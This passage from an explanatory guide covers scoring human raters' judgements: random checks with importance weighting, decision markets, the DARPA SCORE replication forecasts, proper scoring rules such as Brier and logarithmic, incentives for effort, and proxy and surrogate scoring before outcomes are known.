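A rejected supplier has a one in ten chance of entering this sum, and its score is multiplied by ten if it does, so its average contribution equals its unweighted score.

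A wrong verdict scores 1 and a right one 0. Carla's one bad approval counts once. The die picks eight of her 80 rejected suppliers for trial orders, and four deliver. Each of those four rejections was a mistake and counts as ten, so her estimated total is 41 mistakes in 100 verdicts, against a true figure of 42. Dev has nine bad approvals. The die picks four of his 40 rejected suppliers, and one delivers. That mistake also counts as ten, so his estimated total is 19, against a true figure of 18. Dev now correctly ranks above Carla.

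These draws were kind, however. Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less stable, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} s_i^2\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}$$

At a checking probability of 0.1, the last factor is 9, so Carla's 41 hidden mistakes give her estimated total a standard deviation of √(41 × 9), or about 19 mistakes. She would have had 61 mistakes if six of the eight trial suppliers had delivered, and 21 if only two had. Dev's standard deviation is 9. The true difference between them is 24 mistakes, but the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 21, so a single round like this could easily rank them wrongly.

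Raising the probability of a check to 0.5 cuts the standard deviations to about 6 and 3, but Carla's branch would have to place 40 trial orders with suppliers she distrusts. It would cost less to draw exactly eight of her 80 rejected suppliers instead of rolling a die for each. This fixes the number of checks and cuts her standard deviation from 19 to about 13. The developer can also check close calls more often than obvious rejections, because mistakes are most likely there.

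The method fails if the selection probabilities are wrong. If a manager picks the rejected suppliers that look most promising, nobody knows the probability that each one would be picked, so there is no correct number to divide by. Raters also mustn't know which items will be checked, or they will save their effort for those. Some checks are too dangerous to run at any probability, such as buying brake parts from a firm that a rater suspects of faking its tests. Such items must be left out of the score unless another source reveals their outcomes.

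### When a forecast steers the decision

Random checks also address an incentive problem. Suppose the company runs a prediction market in which traders take turns changing the current forecast, and each earns the amount by which their change improves its Brier score. The current forecasts give Norvik a 0.8 chance of delivering and its rival Brandt a 0.75 chance. The company will order from the supplier with the higher final forecast. A trader agrees with the forecast for Norvik but has good reason to believe that Brandt's chance is only 0.25.

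If the trader only corrects Brandt's forecast, the company orders from Norvik, nobody learns how Brandt would have performed, and the trader earns nothing. But the trader could also push Norvik's forecast down to 0.2. The company would then order from Brandt, and the trader could expect to earn (0.75 − 0.25)², or 0.25, for the accurate forecast about Brandt, even though the company should have ordered from Norvik.

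Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that when a decision-maker always takes the option with the highest forecast, symmetrical scoring rules such as Brier's fail to keep even a single expert honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) gave a solution in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and divides the payment by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the company orders from the favourite 90% of the time and from the other supplier 10% of the time. Correcting Brandt's forecast now earns a trader 0.25 on average, whichever supplier is the favourite. Misreporting Norvik's forecast loses (0.8 − 0.2)², or 0.36, on average, so the dishonest trader expects to lose 0.11 overall.

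Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried this with 162 social scientists and 41 published experiments in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They announced that they would replicate the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. A correct share paid one token if the experiment was among the 24 chosen by price. It paid 8.5 tokens (17 ÷ 2) if the experiment was one of the two drawn at random, to make up for the smaller chance of selection.

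Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), as did four of the bottom 12 (33%). Market prices had implied 87% and 30%. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two replication rates overlap. An unpaid survey that the same people answered beforehand did nearly as well as the market, with a Brier score of 0.202 against 0.188, so a developer might reasonably start with a survey.

Many companies would be unwilling to order from Brandt one time in ten just to keep forecasters honest. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, covers the case where the company always follows the expert's recommendation. Paying the expert for an accurate forecast of the result then rewards recommendations whose results are easy to predict. The expert might do very well by recommending a bankrupt supplier and forecasting that nothing will arrive. In one of the paper's examples, the best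 action leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to end badly. If the best action has four possible outcomes, an honest expert who recommends it expects a Brier score of only 0.25, on a version of the score where 1 is perfect, compared with 1 for recommending the bad action.

The paper's main result is that payment can give an expert a strict incentive to report honestly which option is best and how much it is worth on average, but not to report anything else about what might happen if it is chosen. If there are only two possible outcomes, and the company knows what each is worth, it can work out their probabilities from that average. But if Norvik might deliver on time, a week late or never, no such payment can give the expert a strict incentive to report the chance of "never" honestly without undermining the incentive to recommend the best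 option.

What does work is to sell the expert shares in the result. In a simple version, the expert states an expected value *m*, the company later obtains a value *y*, and the expert receives

$$m\,y - \frac{m^2}{2}$$

This amounts to buying *m* shares, each of which pays *y*, at a price that starts at zero and rises with every share. If the true expected value is 0.8, the expert does best by stating 0.8, for an expected profit of 0.32. Recommending an option worth 0.6 would bring an expected profit of 0.18, so the expert also wants to recommend the best option. With several experts, the company must not let anyone bet against the project, since that person would profit from bad advice.

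A rater whose rejection stops an order is in much the same position as this expert. If the developer can test a random sample of rejected answers, ordinary probability scores will work for all of them. If not, the developer can still pay for good recommendations but shouldn't expect reliable probabilities for the options nobody tried.

### SCORE: 3,000 papers and 37 outcomes

The US Defense Department uses social science in its planning and wanted to know which findings to trust, but replicating every study would cost far too much, so many outcomes would be missing. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, began a programme called SCORE to find out whether people or machines could predict which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science coordinated the replications and drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. The main results appeared in April 2026,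 by which time 865 researchers had taken part.

Two teams collected human predictions for about 3,000 of the papers. One, Replication Markets, began each monthly round with a week of individual surveys, then let participants trade on any claim for two weeks. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) report in *Replication Markets* that 508 people registered for the first round of 300 claims and 218 of them traded. The other team, repliCATS, had participants judge each claim, discuss it in a group and then judge it again, as its dataset paper, *repliCATS-SCORE*, explains. The team tried 38 mathematical methods of combining the answers.

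Replication Markets had to pay its forecasters even though most of the claims they forecast would never be tested. The team planned about 100 replications with newly collected data, covering roughly one claim in 30. Its market worked like a lottery because shares in a claim paid out only if someone replicated it. The plan set aside about $900 in prizes for each claim that resolved. Traders had no reason to neglect any claim as long as all had the same chance of being replicated. Results would take at least a year, so the team also gave monthly prizes for the surveys, using surrogate scoring, which grades a forecast against an estimate built from other people's forecasts.

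The market finally paid $142,000 on 121 questions, according to *Forecasting Newsletter*. Twelve of these were about overall replication rates and 30 were about COVID-19 papers. One of the most successful traders complained that because no questions resolved until the end, good forecasters couldn't reinvest their winnings and bad ones never ran out of money. He also found it more profitable to predict price movements than to bet on his own view of each paper.

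The random selection did not go as planned either. The invitation had promised that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random, but Tyner and colleagues explain that the choice depended on which studies researchers had the money, time and expertise to repeat. Psychology accounted for 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of those with completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. Because nobody knows how likely each claim was to be chosen, the scores can't be corrected by dividing each claim's score by that probability. Traders could also have guessed that a short online experiment was more likely to be repeated than a long field study, and put more effort into the claims they expected to be tested.

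*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with 37 independent replications that had a high chance of detecting a real effect.

| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC (range) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions (range) | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

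The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the forecasts rank a randomly chosen claim that replicated above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.76, the forecasts put about three in four such pairs in the right order. The AUC measures discrimination but not calibration, so subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would leave it unchanged.

Thirty-seven outcomes are enough to show that the forecasters did better than guessing. If about half of the claims replicated, the 95% margin of error for an AUC of 0.76 is about 0.16 by a standard approximation, so even the lower end, 0.60, is above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The result also fits earlier work. Liu, Gordon and colleagues report that markets in four previous projects correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 104 replications.

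But 37 outcomes are too few to show which method is better. The difference between 73% and 68% is two claims, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points. Wintle, Smith and colleagues had earlier reported 84% accuracy for the repliCATS approach. The lower figure in SCORE could reflect harder claims, different participants or chance.

The 37 claims support even weaker conclusions about individual forecasters, because most forecasters judged only some of the claims. Even groups are hard to compare. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), a repliCATS study of research from the COVID-19 pandemic, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants. Experience may not help with this task, or there may have been too few claims with outcomes to detect a difference.

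## Choosing the formula that scores a judgement

Once a delivery note settles an item, the developer needs a formula that turns the rater's stated probability and the outcome, 1 or 0, into a score. Raters who know the formula, or work it out from their pay, have a reason to give whatever answer scores best, which under some formulas differs from what they believe.

### Making honesty the best answer

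Scoring forecasts of yes-or-no events by absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome (1 or 0), rewards raters for overstating their confidence. Suppose a rater believes that Norvik has a 0.7 chance of delivering on time. If they report 0.7, they have a 70% chance of an error of 0.3 and a 30% chance of an error of 0.7, which averages 0.42. If they report 1.0, the average error is 0.30, so they do best by claiming to be certain. This happens because the median of the possible outcomes minimises expected absolute error, and the median is 1 for any event that is more likely than not.

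Brier's squared error removes this temptation. The same rater now expects a loss of 0.21 if they report 0.7, 0.25 if they report 0.9 and 0.30 if they report 1.0.

In exact terms, a scoring rule is proper if raters can never improve their expected score by reporting something other than their belief. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. To prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, let *p* be the rater's belief and *q* the report. The expected loss is

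$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report is better than any other.

The developer can turn the score into money by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a fixed fee, for example by paying $2 minus twice the loss. This doesn't change which report is best for the rater. Paying only the top-ranked raters does change it, because a rater may need to give an extreme report to come first.

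### The logarithmic rule

The main alternative is the logarithmic rule. The rater's loss is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The expected loss is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

As the report rises, this falls until *q* reaches *p* and climbs afterwards, so the rule is also strictly proper. The two rules differ most when a confident rater is wrong:

| Report for a statement that turns out false | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
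|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1.0 | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier loss can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that a standard scoring rule can impose an infinite penalty only on someone who gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred. One such mistake would make a rater's average loss permanently infinite, so the usual precaution is to restrict reports to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

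The logarithmic rule is also more sensitive than the Brier score to mistakes in the recorded outcomes. Suppose again that the clerk enters the wrong result for 5% of items. One rater always knows the true outcome and gives it a probability of 0.999, while a less-informed rater always gives it 0.8. The better-informed rater has an average Brier loss of 0.05, against 0.07 for the other. Under the logarithmic rule, the clerk's errors make the less-informed rater score better, with an average loss of 0.29 against 0.35.

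Two proper rules can rank raters differently even when every outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose deliveries like Norvik's arrive on time 70% of the time. Elena gives each delivery a 0.79 probability of being on time, and Farid gives each 0.6. The table shows how much worse each scores on average than a rater who says 0.7.

| | Elena (0.79) | Farid (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Brier loss | 0.0081 | 0.0100 |
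| Extra logarithmic loss | 0.0223 | 0.0216 |

Elena is better by the Brier score and Farid by the logarithmic rule. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), contains a geometric explanation. It uses a graph of the score that an honest rater expects at each possible belief, with higher scores being better. For any strictly proper rule, this curve bends upwards. Each report fixes two scores, one for each outcome, and the straight line between them gives that report's expected score at each possible belief. The line touches the curve where the belief equals the report and runs below it everywhere else. The gap between them at the rater's actual belief is the expected score that the rater loses by misreporting.

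Under the Brier score, the gap is the squared distance between belief and report, so Elena's error of 0.09 produces a smaller gap than Farid's error of 0.10. Under the logarithmic rule, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the same distance more weight near 0 and 1.

The choice of formula matters more for rare events. Suppose 99% of a supplier's brake parts are sound. Elena gives each part a 0.9999 chance of being sound, and Farid gives it 0.95. Elena's extra Brier loss is 0.0001, and Farid's is 0.0016. But a buyer who trusted Elena would expect one faulty part in 10,000 and get one in 100. The logarithmic rule ranks Farid ahead, with an extra loss of 0.025 against Elena's 0.036. It therefore suits raters who judge rare and serious failures, as long as the outcomes are reliable. For ordinary delivery forecasts, the Brier score is easier to explain and less vulnerable to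 one bad entry.

### Yes/no labels and comparisons

In many rating tasks, raters give only a label such as true or false, which doesn't show how sure they are. The simplest solution is to ask "How likely is it that this is true?" instead of "Is this true?" and apply the Brier score to the answers.

Pairwise comparisons can work the same way if a later observation will show which answer was better. Suppose answer A recommends Norvik, answer B recommends Brandt, and the company places a trial order with both. The rater can state the probability that Norvik's goods will arrive first. The purchasing manager's considered verdict can also serve as the outcome. The rules should also cover ties, for example by voiding the item.

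The wording of the question matters when the outcome comes from a panel of people. The economist Paul Healy, in his practical guide for experimenters, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends asking for the probability that one randomly chosen person will do something, rather than the percentage of people who will. Someone with a range of percentages in mind may not know whether to report the most likely one, the middle one or the average. A developer would therefore ask, "How likely is it that a buyer picked at random from our panel will choose A?"

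For some items, raters estimate a quantity, such as the number of days until delivery. Scoring these estimates by their squared distance from the outcome gives raters a reason to report their expected value, as it does for probabilities.

### Written judgements

A rater may also write a comment such as "The certificate is fine, but the delivery date looks optimistic." A developer could ask a language model to mark the comment against what later happened, but raters might learn that long comments with invented details get better marks.

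Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, build on an earlier method that turns text into a list of small claims and scores each one with a proper rule. They tested it on peer grading, where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review serves as the correct answer. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case is correct".
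2. It records whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree becomes the point's base rate.
3. It reads a student's review and records "agree", "disagree" or "no view" for each point.
4. A formula scores each of these answers against the instructor's, and the student's total is the sum.

The scores for each point must be set so that a student who knows the right answer does best by giving it, and a student who knows only the base rate does at least as well by expressing no view as by guessing. Many sets of scores meet both conditions. Lu and colleagues choose the one whose totals come closest to the marks instructors gave the same student reviews. In one example, this choice gave points about correctness more influence on the total than points about clear presentation.

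The data were 516 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.717 with the instructors' marks, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The best version of the earlier method, which did not fit its scores to those marks, reached 0.294. Scores from a language model that simply graded the reviews had a correlation of 0.554.

The method can tolerate some mistakes by the language model. A badly chosen list of points doesn't give students a reason to lie. Misread reviews don't either, as long as the model misreads a student's view of any point less than half the time. But the method treats every view as either certain or absent. Lu and colleagues found that this described their students' reviews fairly well, but in forecasts it would lose the important difference between "may be late" and "will be late". They also scored reviews that students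 had already written, so we don't know how students would write if their marks depended on these scores.

For the supplier comment, the points would be "the certificate is current" and "Norvik will deliver by 31 March", and the outcomes would come from the register and the delivery note. If the rater's confidence matters, the developer can use the language model to find the claims in the comment, then ask the rater how likely each one is to be true.

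### Paying for effort as well as honesty

A proper scoring rule ensures that raters report what they believe, but it may give them very little reason to improve a belief they formed in two seconds.

Suppose the rater who believes the probability is 0.7 could phone Norvik's shipping agent, and that the call is equally likely to move their belief to 0.9 or 0.5. Their expected Brier loss is 0.21 without the call. After the call, their expected loss will be either 0.09 or 0.25, which averages 0.17. If the developer pays $1 per point of Brier score, the call is worth four cents to the rater, so few people would make it.

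Any rule looks better when the developer pays more per point. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, notes that one can always multiply a proper rule or add to it, so one has to put rules on a common scale to compare them fairly.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) scales the score so that, on average, a rater who does no research earns 0 and one who knows the exact probability earns 1. It models research as flipping a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The rater must state the probability that a single flip tomorrow will land heads. Today they can flip the coin as often as they like, at a cost of *c* per flip. After *k* heads in *n* flips, their best estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

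Each extra flip changes the estimate less than the one before, so the expected gain from another flip shrinks. After *n* flips, the gain is about

$$\frac{p(1-p)R''(p)}{2n^2}$$

where *p* is the coin's true chance of heads, *R*(*p*) is what an honest rater with belief *p* expects to earn, and *R*″(*p*) measures how sharply the graph of *R* bends. The rater stops when the gain falls below *c*.

Suppose each flip carries a penalty of 0.0001. If the coin is fair, a rater will flip it about 173 times under the Brier score and 161 times under the logarithmic rule. If its chance of heads is 0.1, the rater will flip it about 104 times under the Brier score and still about 161 times under the logarithmic rule. The Brier score therefore gives raters less reason to investigate unlikely events, which is another argument for using the logarithmic rule on rare failures.

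Neyman and colleagues prove that, when each flip takes little effort, a single number for each rule, which they call the incentivization index, determines the rater's average error. A lower index means a smaller error.

| Rule | Index |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.253 |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 |
| Quadratic (Brier) | 0.279 |
| Spherical, another standard proper rule | 0.296 |

The error is proportional to the index, so it is about 10% larger under the Brier score than under the best possible rule. At a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the average error is about 2.6 percentage points under the Brier score and 2.4 under the best rule. The developer can also reduce the error by paying more, but halving it takes 16 times the pay. To match the best rule, a developer would need to pay almost half as much again when using the Brier score, or about an eighth more when using the logarithmic rule.

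The best rule also depends on how much large errors matter. The logarithmic rule is better than the Brier score if the developer cares about the average error or average squared error, but the Brier score is better if the developer mainly wants to avoid very large errors.

The model fits some work well, such as running a weather simulation repeatedly or asking one more person which advertisement they would click. It fits the supplier forecast less well, because a single phone call might provide the answer. It also assumes that raters calculate the value of each step correctly.

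For research that consists of one step, raters may respond better to a simple bet. The earlier textual method used such a rule, which Lu and colleagues describe as the best one for motivating a single decision to make an effort or not. Suppose 70% of suppliers deliver on time, and raters can say that Norvik is more likely to deliver than that, less likely, or that they have no view. The scores are:

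| Answer | Norvik delivers | Norvik fails |
|---|---|---|
| More likely | 0.71 | 0 |
| Less likely | 0.29 | 1 |
| No view | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rater who has done no research expects a score of 0.5 whichever answer they choose. If they can find out for certain whether Norvik will deliver, they expect 0.80, so the research raises their expected score by 0.30. Under a Brier score on the same scale from 0 to 1, it would raise it by only 0.21. But a rater who believes the probability is 0.75 and one who believes it is 0.99 both answer "more likely", so the developer gets more effort from raters but loses their probabilities.

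### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that raters care only about their average pay. But many people will accept a lower average in return for less risk. Suppose a developer pays $8 minus eight times the Brier loss, and a rater thinks an event has a 0.8 probability. If quadrupling the payment only doubles its value to the rater, they do best by reporting about 0.74 instead of 0.8. This lowers their pay if the event happens but raises it if it doesn't.

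Hossain and Okui, in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying with a lottery instead. The developer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the rater wins a fixed prize if their loss is smaller than that number. A Brier loss of 0.04 therefore gives them a 96% chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, cautious and adventurous raters alike do best by maximising their chance of winning it, which they do by reporting honestly. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that this still assumes the rater values the prize equally whatever happens. That might not be true of a rater who owns shares in Norvik and would need the money more if Norvik failed.

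In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report honestly under this lottery. They ran most of their experiments with students in a University of Pittsburgh laboratory, with about 60 people in each version. In each of ten rounds, the computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants learned the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10. They then stated how likely red was, with an $8 prize at stake. The right answer was on the screen, so the researchers could tell whether each report was honest.

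All participants were told that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payment.

| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all chances | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
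| A description in words, without the figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Explaining the incentives in full nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The average false report was about 17 percentage points off. When the true chance was not 50%, more of the false reports moved towards 50% than towards the nearer end of the scale.

The figures that participants saw help explain why. A person who knows that the urn has an 80% chance of being red wins with probability 84% if they report 0.8 and 83% if they report 0.7. The lower report reduces their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but in the worst case, when the urn is blue, it raises their chance from 36% to 51%. One participant wrote that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning regardless of the urn, and mostly reported 50%.

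Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause. The lottery should have made it irrelevant, and participants' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false reports. The researchers also tested the ordinary quadratic rule online, with 60 people in each group. False reports rose from 25.6% without the payment figures to 39.2% with them, and again attitudes to risk did not predict them. When the researchers removed the forecasting task and asked people only to choose between the pairs of lotteries, most still failed to pick the best pair. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the middle, but it reanalysed the original data and added no new evidence.

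Such distortions could hide real differences between raters. Danz and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of confidence, in which students estimated their chance of coming first in an arithmetic contest. Without the payment figures, men gave estimates 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, mainly because the men's estimates were closer to the middle.

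### Simpler explanations or no incentives at all

Lottery payments solve the theoretical problem of risk aversion, and Danz and colleagues note that these payments did better than the quadratic rule in early comparisons. But they don't guarantee honesty. The calculator removed the pull towards the middle, but its effect on the overall rate of false reports was not statistically significant, and it mainly helped people who did well on a test of careful reasoning.

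The description in words worked better. Participants learned that the computer would draw two random numbers. They would win if the event happened and their report was above the smaller number, or if the event did not happen and their report was below the larger one. This rule is equivalent to the Brier lottery, but the description doesn't show participants what they would gain by shifting a report away from their true belief. It also seems fairer than telling people nothing about how their pay is calculated.

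Raters who work for months may still learn the figures from experience. In another version of the experiment, participants saw only their chance of winning after each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. They did not rise like this when participants learned only which urn the computer had chosen. A developer can therefore tell raters what happened to each supplier, but it may be better to report the raters' earnings as a total over many items.

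Another approach changes how people state their belief. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions of a related lottery method. In the "declarative" version, people state a number. In the "clock" version, the odds of an alternative lottery change step by step, and people choose when to switch to it. The clock version was more accurate when enough participants did not understand the method, but it takes longer than typing a number, which could matter to a rater with hundreds of items.

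Another option is to pay raters a flat fee and ask for their judgements. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared this with two lottery methods in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* and found that the lotteries required significantly more mental effort of participants. A summary by their research network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, concludes that the theoretical advantages of such methods do not always lead to better data. However, Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people reported more accurately with proper incentives than with none.

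A flat fee probably works best when the rater already has the answer. Participants in these experiments often only had to repeat a probability they had been given, so the results are little evidence of whether raters on a flat fee would make the effort to find information, for example by phoning a shipping agent.

Developers can run a similar test on their own raters by mixing in a few items with known chances, such as whether a fair die will land on 5 or 6, and comparing raters who have seen the payment figures with raters who haven't. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reviews many tests of this kind, including those that ask people to choose directly between the payments on offer.

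### Which rule for which task

| Task | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an ordinary claim or forecast is true | Brier score on a stated probability |
| Judging rare, serious failures with reliable outcomes | Logarithmic rule, with limits on extreme reports |
| Comparing two answers when a later outcome will favour one | Brier score on the probability that the first answer wins |
| Estimating a quantity, such as days until delivery | Squared error |
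| Deciding whether to make one costly check | A bet on whether the event is more or less likely than usual |
| Writing comments that contain several claims | A textual scoring rule, or a separate probability for each claim |
| Stating a preference that no outcome can settle | None of these rules |

For most of these tasks, a developer could start with the Brier score, briefly explain the payment to raters in words, and tell them plainly that honest answers earn the most. If raters are honest but poorly informed, raising the pay for accuracy or making research easier is likely to help more than switching to a more sophisticated formula.

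## Scoring raters before the outcome is known

The Brier score for the Norvik forecast depends on a delivery note that may not exist until 31 March. The developer has to decide long before then whose judgements to trust. Until the note exists, the developer can only compare a rater's reports with a substitute, such as the answer to an older question, an early sign of how the order is going, or what other raters said.

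### Questions with known answers

The most direct method is to mix items with known answers into the rater's work and score those items immediately. For example, a clerk could look up 30 quality certificates and add statements about them to the forecasts.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* sets two requirements for golden questions. Their answers should be certain, because if thoughtful people would split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer can't be used to judge whether a rater was careful. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, since raters who recognise them can answer them carefully and rush everything else.

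The experiment with 90 online workers tested the second requirement. Each worker saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine were known-answer questions. For 45 workers, these two looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common survey trick for catching people who aren't reading. The researchers then looked at how well the workers did on the other seven pairs.

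| Type of known-answer question | Accuracy of workers who got both right | Accuracy of workers who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good workers from bad ones better, but the evidence is weak. With seven questions, one answer changes a person's score by 14 points, so both gaps amount to less than one answer per person. The seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about who would do well on hard ones. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred known-answer questions, far more than the two in its own test.

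Raters can also identify the known-answer questions more easily when the set is small. The paper cites an attack that Checco, Bates and Demartini published in 2018, in which workers identify these questions. Repetition alone can be enough. Suppose 100 raters each judge 100 items, ten of which come from a pool of 20 known-answer questions, while three raters judge each ordinary item. Each known-answer question then reaches about 50 raters. If a dozen raters compare the items they saw, the ones that keep recurring are almost certainly known-answer questions. The developer can retire questions before this happens, but that requires a steady supply of new ones.

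Old forecasts can serve as test items. The developer can give raters a statement that resolved last quarter, with its original date and only the information available then, so it looks exactly like current work. The outcome is known, but no careful rater could have been certain of it beforehand. A rater who gave a supplier a 0.8 chance of succeeding may have judged well even if the supplier failed, so the developer has to average Brier scores over many old items instead of counting mistakes.

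Raters may also remember what happened, or look it up. Turtel and colleagues could restrict their language model to news from before a cut-off date, but a developer can't restrict a person's knowledge that way. Old items therefore work best when the events were too obscure for raters to have heard of them. Certificates avoid the problem of luck, but they mainly measure whether a rater checks, which may have little to do with skill at forecasting deliveries.

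### Scoring against the average forecast

Proxy scoring evaluates raters on the items they are working on now. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) replace the outcome in the Brier formula with a stand-in probability, which could be the average of all the raters' forecasts. If a rater reports *q* and the stand-in is *m*, the loss is (*q* − *m*)².

Let θ be the true chance that Norvik delivers. If the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but equals θ on average, the expected loss is

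$$E[(q-m)^2] = (q-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

The variance doesn't depend on the report, so raters do best by reporting what they believe, as under the ordinary Brier score. But if the stand-in is too high by 0.1 on average, raters do best by reporting 0.1 more than they believe.

A plain average is usually biased because it is too timid. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal odds. Two forecasters each flip it once in private, and both see heads. Each should give the next flip a 0.68 chance of heads, so their average is also 0.68. But someone who knew about both flips would say 0.76. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push the average forecast *a* away from 0.5:

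$$m = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}$$

An average of 0.7 for Norvik becomes 0.84. A rater who said 0.8 has an early loss of 0.002, and one who said 0.2 has an early loss of 0.42.

Witkowski and colleagues tested this on a year of data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied the US intelligence community with geopolitical forecasts. The data covered 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They took the 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and used the real outcomes to decide who was better. They then checked how often the same person came out ahead when a score was applied to other questions.

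Even two sets of real outcomes agreed on the better forecaster only 71% of the time when each set had 30 questions. If scores on each set identify the truly better forecaster with probability *c*, the two sets will agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)², which equals 0.71 when *c* is about 0.82. Scores on 30 real outcomes therefore rank the wrong person higher nearly one time in five. Proxy scores on 30 questions agreed with the real outcomes 65% of the time, which implies they identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

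With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes. A single real outcome gives the better score to whoever made the more extreme forecast in the direction events happened to take. The proxy usually lies between 0 and 1, so scores based on it depend less on luck. From the fifth question on, scoring against real outcomes improved faster.

The proxy did better at a narrower task. Its scores on 30 open questions agreed with the eventual outcomes of those same questions 71% of the time, the same rate as when scores on 30 resolved questions were used to predict a new set. A developer who only wants to know whose forecasts to trust in the current batch may therefore lose little by using the proxy.

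However, the test shows how well the proxy works when forecasters aren't trying to score well on it. The tournament scored its forecasters on real outcomes, so the people whose forecasts made up the average had a reason to be honest. If raters know that the average decides their score, they have a reason to guess the average instead. The proxy is also unfair to well-informed raters who disagree with the average. If Norvik fails, the rater who said 0.2 will have been closest to the truth but will have spent three months with one of the worst scores.

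### Correcting for an unreliable early sign

Some early signs of the outcome don't come from raters. Suppose a shipping agent states on 31 January whether each order is on schedule. In past years, the agent's statement was favourable for 80% of the orders that went on to arrive on time, and for 10% of those that didn't. If the developer scores raters as if the statement were the outcome, a rater who thinks Norvik has a 0.8 chance of delivering on time gets the best score on average by reporting 0.66, the chance of a favourable statement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1).

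Surrogate scoring, from Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, removes this distortion. Let *S*(*q*, 1) be the ordinary score for report *q* if the event happens, and *S*(*q*, 0) the score if it doesn't. Let *e*₁ be the share of true events that the early sign misses, and *e*₀ the share of false ones that it wrongly reports as true. The rater's score after a favourable sign is

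$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1) - e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

and after an unfavourable sign it is

$$\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0) - e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

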